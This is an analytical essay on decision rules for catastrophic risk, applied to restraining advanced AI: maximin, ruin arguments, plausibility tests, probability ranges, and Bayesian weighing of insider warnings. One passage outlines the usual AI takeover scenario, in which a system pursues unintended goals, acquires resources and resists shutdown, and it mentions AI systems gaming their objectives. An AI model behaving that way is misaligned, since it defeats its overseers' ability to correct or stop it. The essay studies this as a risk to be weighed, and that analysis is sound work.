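The choice under maximin therefore depends on whether anyone has listed a state in which restraint fails, even if that state is almost impossible. Nearly every real safeguard against extinction can fail, so a government following maximin would pay for almost none of them, even though many people associate the rule with extreme caution.

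The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson discussed a similar case in 1997. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. Some think it would, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die regardless. The chemical would also harm animals that drink from the lake. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Hansson accepts this as the cautious choice, since adding the chemical could lead to the worst outcome. Minimax regret, a related rule that compares each outcome with the best one available in the same state of the world, favours adding the chemical.

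Hansson's verdict is reasonable for the lake, where the treatment does nearly half as much harm as the disaster. It is much less reasonable when the disaster is extinction and the extra loss is 2 units, which nobody would be alive to experience. A defender of maximin could treat −1,000 and −1,002 as equally bad and break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes. These are −1,000 for proceeding and −2 for restraint, so the rule would favor restraint. But this brings back the opposite fault, because the rule would favor restraint at every probability above zero.

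The economist John Harsanyi made the classic objection to maximin in 1975. A New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. He would have to fly to Chicago to take the better job, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, he must stay in New York, however safe flying is. Harsanyi concluded that it is irrational to base a decision entirely on a very unlikely outcome.

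### Limits on maximin

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, agrees that maximin is a bad general rule. In 2006 he proposed using it only when four conditions hold, three of which come from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options it rejects must have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that these outcomes must be realistic. His everyday example is insurance, where people accept a small, certain loss to avoid ruin.

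Harsanyi's example does not meet these conditions, because the New Yorker cares a great deal about the better job and airlines have good accident statistics. The conditions also explain the odd result in the table. Gardiner's version requires an option that guarantees an acceptable minimum. If catastrophe might happen despite restraint, neither option guarantees one, and his principle does not apply. It supports restraining AI only if restraint would remove every realistic chance of catastrophe, which few supporters of restraint claim.

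Even if restraint were certain to work, people would disagree about whether the other conditions hold. Narayanan and Kapoor would grant that there are no reliable probabilities, but they doubt that the worst outcomes are realistic. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure major diseases cares a great deal about the gains restraint would give up. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's project, arguing that no single rule or formula can capture precaution. It instead offers a few precautionary practices from navigation.

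Another critic, Greg Bognar, thinks Gardiner's principle is unnecessary. He argues that treating all possible outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected value gives the same advice wherever the principle applies, and also works in other cases. With the three states in the table, this method gives an expected loss of about 667 units for proceeding and 335 for restraint, so it favours restraint. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. If "no catastrophe" were split into 998 different harmless futures, the expected losses would be 2 and 3 units, and the method would favour proceeding. Hansson calls this reasoning the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats an unfamiliar situation as if it were a casino game with known odds.

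Decision-makers can also give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to justify this. An ambiguity-averse person who can't settle on a precise probability decides as if the unfavourable probabilities were correct. A risk-avoidant person may have precise probabilities but gives more weight to the worse scenarios. Under both attitudes, a plane crash can be too unlikely to affect the decision, so Harsanyi's objection doesn't defeat them.

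The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection in 2006, arguing that every serious formulation of the precautionary principle as a decision rule conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. One such condition is that if an option's harmless outcomes become slightly worse, some reduction in its chance of disaster should make the option exactly as good as it was before. A rule that always prefers the option with the lower chance of disaster violates this condition, because under that rule even the smallest reduction in the chance of disaster more than makes up for any loss elsewhere.

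Peterson had described a stricter rule in 2003, which removes any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some limit. If the limit were −900 units, the rule would remove both proceeding and restraint in the earlier example, leaving the government with no options.

Randall replies that Peterson's proof assumes a complete list of outcomes and at least a ranking of how likely they are. He says precaution is meant for situations where people lack this information, so he isn't surprised that it performs badly where ordinary risk management works well. This reply covers fewer cases than it seems to, because people usually have some idea of which dangers are more likely, even without exact figures, and a rule that ignores it is hard to defend. Steel's version of precaution avoids the problem because it adjusts the remedy to the strength of the evidence and the size of the threat.

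In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) also proposes his own principle, that regulators should take special precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of avoiding an enormous loss, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some dangers have no known probability. The first two justify precautions only to correct mistakes that a careful calculation of expected loss would also avoid. The third could justify a greater margin of safety than that calculation would support.

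### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule for a narrower set of dangers. They would apply the precautionary principle only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, and use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, even when it is severe. They accept cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear energy because an accident would not threaten the whole world. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and interbreed with wild ones, and nobody could recall them.

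Taleb and colleagues begin with a gambler who repeatedly takes a small risk of losing everything. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin on each bet, he has a 63% chance of being ruined within 10,000 bets and a 99% chance within 50,000. Each bet looks reasonable, but the same reasoning justifies the next one. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

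This is a good argument for judging a small risk as part of a series. A government that allows one technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction should ask how many others it would allow at the same risk. But ruin is inevitable only if the risks continue indefinitely without shrinking fast enough. If the first risk were 1 in 10,000 and each new one were half as large as the last, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 1 in 5,000. A limit on the total risk would then protect humanity without forbidding every risky technology.

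Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad. Destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because survivors can rebuild but extinction is permanent. Any nonzero probability of ruin then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

If the loss in the earlier example is infinite, restraint still halves the probability of catastrophe, but half of an infinite expected loss is infinite. The calculation therefore gives the government no reason to prefer restraint, even if it were free. The government could instead minimise the chance of ruin before considering anything else, but it would then have to accept any finite loss to lower that chance by one in a quadrillion, which is the fanaticism that Pascal's mugger exploits.

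Taleb and colleagues avoid some of these consequences by treating certain risks as practically zero. Life has survived trillions of small natural variations over three billion years, so nobody needs to worry that a small act like scratching their nose will end it. New technologies have no such record, so for these Taleb and colleagues consider whether harm could spread. They think scientists can judge this without knowing exactly what the harm would be.

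The capacity to spread is by itself a poor guide to whether something could cause ruin. Many new things spread around the world, including songs and smartphones, and few of them are dangerous in this way. A critic who counts a modified crop among those few has to explain how it would lead to a global collapse. Refusing a crop can also do harm. Scientists developed golden rice to provide vitamin A to people whose diets lack it. Taleb and colleagues answer that vitamin supplements and less wasteful farm policies could meet such needs without the risk. That is reasonable where these alternatives reach people. Where they don't, someone still has to weigh the known harm of vitamin A deficiency against a disaster that critics haven't specified.

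They do recognise that precautions can be dangerous. When possible, they would remove the source of a threat rather than add something new to counter it, since a complicated intervention may have unforeseen effects. For AI, this suggests that not building a dangerous system is safer than building a second one to guard it.

### Which threats are plausible enough

All these rules need a way to exclude fantasies. Otherwise anyone could demand precautions by inventing a large enough disaster. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a threat must first have enough evidence behind it to count as a real possibility. Its size matters only after that, when larger disasters need less further evidence to justify precautions. His example of a threat that fails at the first stage is the fear that 5G telephone networks will damage people's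 health. This fear has no credible scientific basis, so the number of people who would be affected is irrelevant.

Plausibility differs from probability. The philosopher David Resnik thinks a threat can be plausible even if it is almost certain not to happen, provided there are scientific arguments for taking it seriously. Hopster points out that the two are still connected, because anyone who calls something a real possibility must have some evidence for it, and that evidence supports at least a vague probability. A plausibility test is therefore a rough way of sorting threats for which a precise probability would be misleading.

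Philosophers have proposed several tests for judging whether a threat is plausible. One is whether anyone can explain how the disaster would happen. Others are whether it fits established science, whether anything similar has happened before, and whether the case for it has survived criticism by experts. The table applies these tests to four threats.

| Threat | Known mechanism | Fits established science | Partial precedents | Survives expert criticism |
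|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | Yes | Yes | Many impacts, some very large | Yes |
| Collider disaster | Speculative | Only on unproven theories | Similar natural collisions did no harm | No |
| AI takeover | In outline | Yes | For some of the steps | Experts are divided |
| Alien invasion | No detailed account | Nothing rules it out | Only conquests by humans | Little evidence to examine |

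An asteroid strike passes every test of plausibility. Physicists understand how an impact causes damage, there are craters all over the Earth, and a large impact probably killed the dinosaurs. The remaining uncertainty is when the next one will come, and governments can reduce it by paying for telescopes.

A mechanism alone does not make a threat plausible enough to act on. Before physicists switched on the most powerful particle accelerators, for example, some people feared that collisions might create a tiny black hole or an exotic form of matter that would consume the planet. The proposed mechanisms were specific, but cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and other bodies with even greater energy for billions of years, and physicists who reviewed the proposals found no credible danger. A regulator might have stopped the experiments if a mechanism were enough, but would have allowed them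 after also considering precedents and expert criticism.

An alien invasion, by contrast, is not ruled out by any law of physics, and experts can't refute it because there is hardly any evidence to argue about. European conquests suggest what might happen if a more advanced civilisation arrived, but they give no reason to think that one will. If a threat only had to be consistent with science to count as plausible, the strong version of the principle might forbid astronomers from sending radio messages to other stars. Taleb and colleagues discuss a similar objection about the Loch Ness monster, and answer that the monster could do no harm beyond the lake. That answer doesn't work for aliens, who could threaten everyone, so the principle needs a minimum standard of evidence to exclude them.

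In the example usually credited to Stuart Russell, the reliable message from aliens would meet that standard because it would be direct evidence that they existed and were coming.

An AI takeover falls between the asteroid and the aliens. In the usual account, a highly capable system pursues a goal its developers never intended, and it acquires resources and resists being switched off because both help it achieve that goal. No known law of nature prevents machines from becoming more capable than people. Some of the steps have precedents. AI systems have often scored well in ways their designers didn't want, and computer worms have spread far beyond their creators' control. The extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived is a much looser precedent for the last step, the takeover itself. No AI system has yet gone through the whole sequence.

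Expert criticism hasn't ruled out an AI takeover as it ruled out the collider disaster. LeCun and other sceptics have given reasons for doubt, but they have no evidence comparable to the cosmic rays, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey still gave a disaster of this kind a 5% chance. On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably treat a takeover as a real possibility. She would have less reason to if the many people who believe in the threat all relied on the same untested argument, because Hopster also asks for independent lines of evidence.

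These tests can also be too strict. In 1939 nuclear physicists could explain how an atomic bomb might work, but nobody had ever seen one explode. A regulator who insisted on a close precedent would have dismissed the danger until 1945. New technologies will often lack close precedents, so it makes more sense to treat precedents as strengthening a case than to require them. The boundary of plausibility will remain vague, but it can still be clear enough to classify an asteroid impact as a plausible catastrophe and one caused by 5G as implausible.

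A threat that passes the plausibility test deserves some precaution, and the kind depends on why people are uncertain. Hopster suggests that when the findings are preliminary, the response should lean towards more research. When the uncertainty comes from the system itself, research is unlikely to reduce it soon, and the money may do more good elsewhere. AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers can test how present systems behave, but they may not be able to predict how a much more capable one would.

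On this approach, a plausible but poorly understood danger justifies testing and monitoring well before it justifies a ban. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's sliding scale of justification. Supporters and critics of precaution can therefore agree on many early measures against an AI takeover. They are more likely to disagree about licences and bans, because the case for these depends much more on how likely a takeover is and whether restraint would prevent it.

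## Deciding with ranges of probability

A government considering a ban on advanced AI needs some idea of how likely an AI takeover is, but the evidence may be too weak to support any single figure. Many statisticians, economists and philosophers think the government should then use a range of probabilities. If nothing it knows favours 3% over 0.01%, it should take both seriously and look for a policy that does tolerably well under either.

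### Thin evidence

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) illustrates the idea with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has statistics on what such people carry, so it is hard to see why the chance that the next object is toothpaste should be 54% and not 18% or 91%. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest, but Elga argues against using one.

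Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person with imprecise beliefs to a committee whose members each hold a precise probability that the evidence allows. The person thinks restraint is better than proceeding if every member does, and has no settled opinion if the members disagree.

A range can show how much evidence lies behind a forecast. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin that may be bent. Someone who has to give a single number for the chance of heads will probably say 50% for both. With ranges, she can say close to 50% for the first coin and 0 to 100% for the second.

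Many people seem to care whether they know the odds when they bet. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. A range of probabilities can fit both, because the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and a cautious person may prefer bets with known odds. But some experiments have found this pattern less often than researchers expected, and people who show it may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

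Defenders of single probabilities reply that thin evidence can be reflected in how easily a probability would change with new evidence. One more toss should hardly change the estimate for the well-tested coin, but could greatly change the estimate for the other. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley, Helgeson and Hill quote in *Climate Change Assessments*, advises climate policymakers to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". On this view, a government should use its best estimate of the probability, even if that estimate is poor, and stay ready to revise it.

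### Belief and plausibility

In CSET's die example, Belief in a star was 1/6 and Plausibility was 4/6. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) applies the same idea to expert estimates, splitting each one into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to 100%. Belief is the evidence for the catastrophe, and Plausibility is that evidence plus the ignorance.

The method suits evidence that supports only one conclusion. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. A juror then has 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation is evidence of neither guilt nor innocence.

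Lohn gets back to an ordinary probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by the total evidence for and against, which gives 1/3 for the die. Very different states of knowledge can therefore produce the same probability. People can also have the same Belief but give very different probabilities. Lohn uses invented figures to show that the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project could have had identical Belief, even though they started at 0.1% and 25%.

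| | Belief (evidence for) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

If these were the real figures, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it. Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that they differ in Belief too, but nobody can tell whether they do from a single probability. He recommends that policymakers also ask experts, separately, how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and that it won't.

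The method is less reliable for combining experts' forecasts. If one expert says 15% and another says 20%, the analyst has to guess what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%, and the result depends heavily on that guess.

| How the analyst treats the two estimates | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The remainder is evidence against; discard conflicts (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
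| The remainder is evidence against; count conflicts as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
| As in Dempster's rule, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable and both read the same evidence | 5.2% | 75% |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, so their evidence for one accumulates. In the second and third rows, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and on safety with a weight of 68%. They conflict on the other 29%. Dempster's rule removes this conflict and scales up the rest to total 100%, which raises the weight on catastrophe from 3% to 4.2%.

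So the same two estimates can give a Belief of anything from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges this as an important shortcoming, and warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper limits on the probability. An event can also score high on Plausibility just because there is little evidence against it, as an alien invasion would, whereas Hopster's test for a real possibility requires evidence in favour. Lohn's two extra questions are therefore more useful to a minister than the combined figures.

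### When the range includes the break-even point

Suppose a government's advisers agree only that the probability of catastrophe is between 0.01% and 3%. In the earlier example, a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 units, and restraint halved its probability but lost 2 units. The expected loss is then between 0.1 and 30 units from proceeding, and between 2.05 and 17 units from restraint. If the whole range were above the break-even probability of 0.4%, restraint would be better and the advisers' disagreement wouldn't affect the choice. Because the range extends both above and below 0.4%, the government needs a further rule to decide.

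| Rule | Proceed | Restrain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin expected utility: best worst-case expected result | −30 | −17 | Restrain |
| Minimax regret over the three states: smallest possible regret | 998 | 2 | Restrain |
| Minimax regret over the range of probabilities | 13 | 1.95 | Restrain |
| Weighted average, with 90% on the best case | −3.09 | −3.55 | Proceed |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out maxmin expected utility in 1989. Unlike maximin, which compares the worst outcomes however unlikely they are, it still uses probabilities. If the range ran only from 0.01% to 0.1%, the worst expected results would be −1 for proceeding and −2.5 for restraint, so under this rule the government should proceed. But the rule ranks options only by their worst expected result within the range, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of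 the models economists use to study climate policy, describes its advice as often too conservative.

Under minimax regret, a government that proceeds has a regret of 998 units if a catastrophe comes that restraint would have prevented, because it loses 1,000 units when it could have lost 2. A government that restrains the technology can never have a regret of more than the 2 units it loses through restraint.

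That comparison ignores probability, so it can lead to plainly bad choices. If restraint meant losing 20 units, its expected result would range from −20.05 to −35, worse than proceeding at every probability in the range. But the largest regrets would be 980 for proceeding and 20 for restraint, so following the rule would still mean choosing restraint.

The rule in the third row of the table avoids this by comparing expected results at each probability. At 3%, a government that proceeds does 13 units worse than it could have, and at 0.01%, a government that chooses restraint does 1.95 units worse. With these two options, the rule gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, about 1.5%. Elga thinks rules that rely on the midpoint defeat the purpose of having a range. He argues that anyone who finds it strange for evidence to fix a probability at exactly 45% should find it just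 as strange to say that a ticket paying $100 if the event happens is worth exactly $45.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the government then rejects can also change which policy it should choose. Suppose a third policy, accelerating the technology, brings a guaranteed gain of 20 units but doubles the probability of catastrophe. The largest regrets are then 23 for accelerating, 19.9 for proceeding and 21.85 for restraint. The government should now proceed, although nothing about proceeding or restraint has changed.

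The weighted average lets a government decide how cautious to be. Restraint is the better choice under this rule if the weight on the best case is below about 87%, and proceeding is better above that. Evidence about AI can't show what the weight should be, so two governments with the same range and loss estimates could reasonably make different choices.

### Testing policies in many futures

Decision rules like these are ways to choose from a fixed list of options. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, researchers at RAND, described robust decision making, a method for improving the list. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, without first deciding how likely each one is. If the policy fails in some scenarios, they look for what those scenarios have in common, revise the policy to deal with them, and test it again.

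In a 2010 paper, Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a southern California water agency's long-term plan. The plan could become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. Allowing the agency to adapt its plan over time eliminated many of the high-cost outcomes, and expanding groundwater storage and water recycling sooner eliminated more of them. The agency could see that the revised plan was better without knowing the probability of a drought.

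*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the method to economic models of climate change, which differ in their basic structure. Nobody can say with confidence which model is right. The study samples the different structures without giving each a probability, and finds that making policy robust to them leads to faster cuts in emissions.

The government in the earlier example could test restraint in the same way. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is either 0.01% or 3%, restraint costs either 2 or 20 units, and it removes either half of the danger or only a hundredth. Restraint beats proceeding in only one of the eight combinations, where the probability is 3%, restraint costs 2 units, and it removes half of the danger. Restraint is therefore as vulnerable to costing too much or removing too little of the danger as it is to the danger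 being small, and a minister could work on the first two problems without settling p. The count of one in eight isn't an argument against restraint unless the eight combinations are about equally likely.

Advocates of such methods for AI point out that governments have prepared for the wrong disaster before. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) therefore ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises. They drew up 28 scenarios, chosen for variety instead of likelihood, that involve loss of control, concentrated power, biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also listed 65 capabilities, such as cutting off a dangerous system's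 computing power.

In a pilot, they rated 13 of the capabilities and ranked them under five decision rules. One rule counted every scenario in which a capability would help without doing serious harm, while another counted only existential disasters. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under every rule except one that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Under that rule, containing systems already in use came first, with 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions fell to 4%.

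If the general pattern held up, a government could start preparing before it had agreed on a probability or on how cautious to be. The evidence for the pattern is still weak, because the research team assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral, since the choice of scenarios then determines how much each threat counts. For example, a list with twice as many cyberattacks would favour capabilities that work against cyberattacks.

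### Higher stakes and wider ranges

The IPCC rates likelihood and confidence separately, using fixed phrases for each. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very unlikely" a chance of at most 10%, while confidence has five levels from very low to very high. In 2013, the IPCC had high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would likely warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. It considered warming of more than 6°C very unlikely, but only with medium confidence.

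Bradley and colleagues point out that scientists can usually gain confidence by giving a wider range. In their illustration, the chance of more than 6°C of warming is between 0 and 10% with medium confidence, and between 0 and 20% with high confidence. Both statements are based on the same evidence, so a government has to choose which to use.

One of the three, the decision theorist Brian Hill, had proposed in 2013 that the choice should depend on the stakes. A passenger deciding whether to board a bus without a ticket can rely on a rough estimate of the chance of being caught, but a government deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town should consider every probability of an accident that it can't confidently rule out.

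Suppose scientists have medium confidence that the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 0.3%, and high confidence that it is between 0.01% and 3%. If all the losses in the earlier example were a thousand times smaller, a government following Hill could use the narrow range, and proceeding would be better at every probability in that range. With the full losses, it would use the wide range, and maxmin expected utility would favour restraint. An ordinary calculation of expected loss can't distinguish the two cases, because shrinking every loss by the same factor leaves the break-even probability at 0.4%.

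Hill's approach also divides the work between scientists, who say how wide the range must be at each level of confidence, and elected politicians, who decide how much confidence they need. Scientists who report only one range make part of that decision for the politicians. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend reporting ranges at more than one confidence level where the evidence allows.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the proposal is unworkable. For most climate variables, scientists have not derived all the probability distributions that fit the evidence, and nobody has found a principled way to rank those distributions by confidence. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply that they never insisted on a particular way of forming confidence judgements, and that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report used a version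 of the procedure. The difficulty would be greater for AI, because most of the evidence for a p(doom) is argument, whereas climate scientists can check a proposed warming range against temperature records and evidence from past climates.

### Consistency over time

Elga's main argument against ranges of probability involves two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. For someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 10% and 80%, the expected value of Bet A is between −$5 and $12.50, and that of Bet B is between −$7.50 and $10. If a rational person may refuse any bet whose expected value might be negative, she may refuse A and then B, even though she knew in advance that taking both would bring a certain profit.

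She could avoid this by planning to take B if she refuses A. Elga objects that B offers the same money with the same chances whether or not she has refused A, so someone who cares only about money has no new reason to take it. He concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities.

Elga (2012) later withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepting that someone who follows maxmin expected utility and thinks ahead will take both bets. She knows that if she refuses A she will also refuse B and gain nothing, whereas if she takes A she will also take B and gain $5. But oddly, the same rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, because new evidence can widen the range of probabilities, which can make the worst case worse.

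In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. This is persuasive for a person who keeps track of her own choices, but less reassuring for a government, because ministers change. One minister might restrict a technology and the next might lift the restriction before it has prevented anything, and each could defend the decision as reasonable within the same range of probabilities. The country would then bear the losses from the restriction without gaining any protection.

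### The ends of the range

Critics also object that someone who can't justify a probability of 1% can't justify a range from 0.01% to 3% either, since its two ends are just as arbitrary. One answer is that the ends can be vague, and Lyon (2017) models credences as both vague and imprecise. A more practical answer is that their exact values often don't matter. Under maxmin expected utility, the government in the example should choose restraint whenever the top of the range is above 0.4%, so it doesn't need to know whether the top is 3% or 5%. The objection is much stronger when the top is close to 0.4%.

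A government can't avoid the problem by allowing every probability from 0 to 100%. Ordinary evidence can never change that range, because 0% stays at 0%, 100% stays at 100%, and the probabilities between them still fill the gap. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as the natural result of claiming complete ignorance, and noted that a slightly narrower range can still produce reasonable conclusions. With a starting range of 0.01% to 3%, evidence ten times more probable if the danger is real than if it isn't would give a new range of about 0.1% to 24%. The new range is wider in percentage points, but both ends are higher, and further evidence could move the whole range above the break-even point.

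Wide ranges also give extreme forecasters great influence. If a thousand experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01% and one puts it at 1%, a government that includes every estimate has a range from 0.01% to 1%. Maxmin expected utility then favours restraint, and the thousand have no influence. A rule based only on the best case would give the same influence to the most complacent forecaster.

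The usual reply is that a government needn't include every opinion that the evidence fails to refute. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 to admit only probabilities that meet a threshold of reliability. The government could also weight the estimates by how much it trusts each forecaster. With equal weights, the 1,001 forecasts average about 0.011%, which favours proceeding, but this reduces the range to a single probability again. Some economists have developed intermediate rules, which weight the estimates but penalise options whose expected results vary widely across them. These rules require exact weights, which may be as hard to justify as an exact probability. Under any of these approaches, the government still has to judge whether the forecaster who says 1% is unreliable or has noticed something that the other thousand missed.

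## What a warning from an insider, an enthusiast or a critic is worth

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years training large models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that Coxon himself put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%.

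### Who agreed and who didn't

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied within hours that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also said current risks were low. This is consistent with his forecast for the decade, which mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

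Other researchers supported the warning, but not all made the same claim. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic said senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called Coxon's fear a common sentiment among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that AI could go badly for humanity in many ways but he didn't know his own probability of literal extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of loss of control "in the very near term".

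Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the fears as a "doom loop". He thought the free market and cooperation between companies and government could limit the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted some regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, treated Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs as credible. But Marcus argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that those colleagues have no special expertise in how the world works outside their own field.

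### How far one warning should move an estimate

A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that it is more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose an insider would warn the public with a probability of 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it weren't. The warning then has a Bayes factor of 2, so it doubles the odds that the danger is real. A listener who starts with a 5% credence in the danger has odds of 1 to 19. The warning raises them to 2 to 19, or a credence of about 9.5%.

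Silence is also evidence. The same insider would stay silent with a probability of 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.7 if it weren't, so her silence should lower the listener's credence to about 2.9%. Someone who takes every warning as evidence of danger but ignores the people who stay silent will become more worried whether or not the danger is real.

If five insiders reach their views independently, each warning doubles the odds, and together they raise the credence to about 63%. But suppose four of them are mostly repeating what the first one told them, so that each of those four warnings has a Bayes factor of only 1.05. All five together then raise the credence to about 11%, hardly more than a single warning does.

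Listeners also tend to hear only from people who speak up, and a large company nearly always has someone who does. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.6% chance of warning the public if the danger were real and a 0.3% chance if it weren't. The chance of at least one warning would be 99.8% if the danger were real and 95% if it weren't.

| What the listener learns | Bayes factor | Credence, starting from 5% |
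|---|---|---|
| One particular insider warns | 2 | 9.5% |
| She stays silent | 0.57 | 2.9% |
| Five insiders warn independently | 32 | 63% |
| Five warn, four mostly repeating the first | 2.4 | 11% |
| At least one of 1,000 employees warns | 1.05 | 5.2% |
| Exactly three of the 1,000 warn | 0.40 | 2.0% |
| Exactly six of the 1,000 warn | 3.2 | 14% |

In this example, three warnings from the company are reassuring, because a real danger would probably have produced more. Nobody has measured these probabilities for any real company, so a listener has to estimate them, and reasonable people will differ. But the calculation shows that the worth of a warning depends on how likely the person was to give it even if there were no real danger, and on how many others could have given it and didn't.

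The size of a warning's audience is not evidence that the warning is right. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Lambert, an AI researcher, points out that people had warned about AI for years without reaching much beyond their own community. He thinks a summer of security incidents and mathematical breakthroughs had made the public more willing to listen, and that the views that spread included some of the most extreme. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days, but seeing it a dozen times gave a reader no more evidence than seeing it once.

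### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics think that extinction warnings are a sales technique. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a company that warns its product could end the world is also claiming that its work is important enough to deserve unprecedented investment. Other critics say that companies want to distract people from the harm AI already does, or that they want strict rules that only large firms could afford to follow.

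Someone who suspects that the warnings are marketing should give them less weight but not ignore them. Suppose there is an even chance that the speaker is a marketer, who would warn whether or not the danger was real. The probability of a warning is then 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.65 if it isn't, so the Bayes factor falls from 2 to about 1.2 and the listener's credence rises only to 6.1%. If the listener then learns for certain that the speaker is sincere, the credence returns to 9.5% but goes no higher, because sincere people are often wrong.

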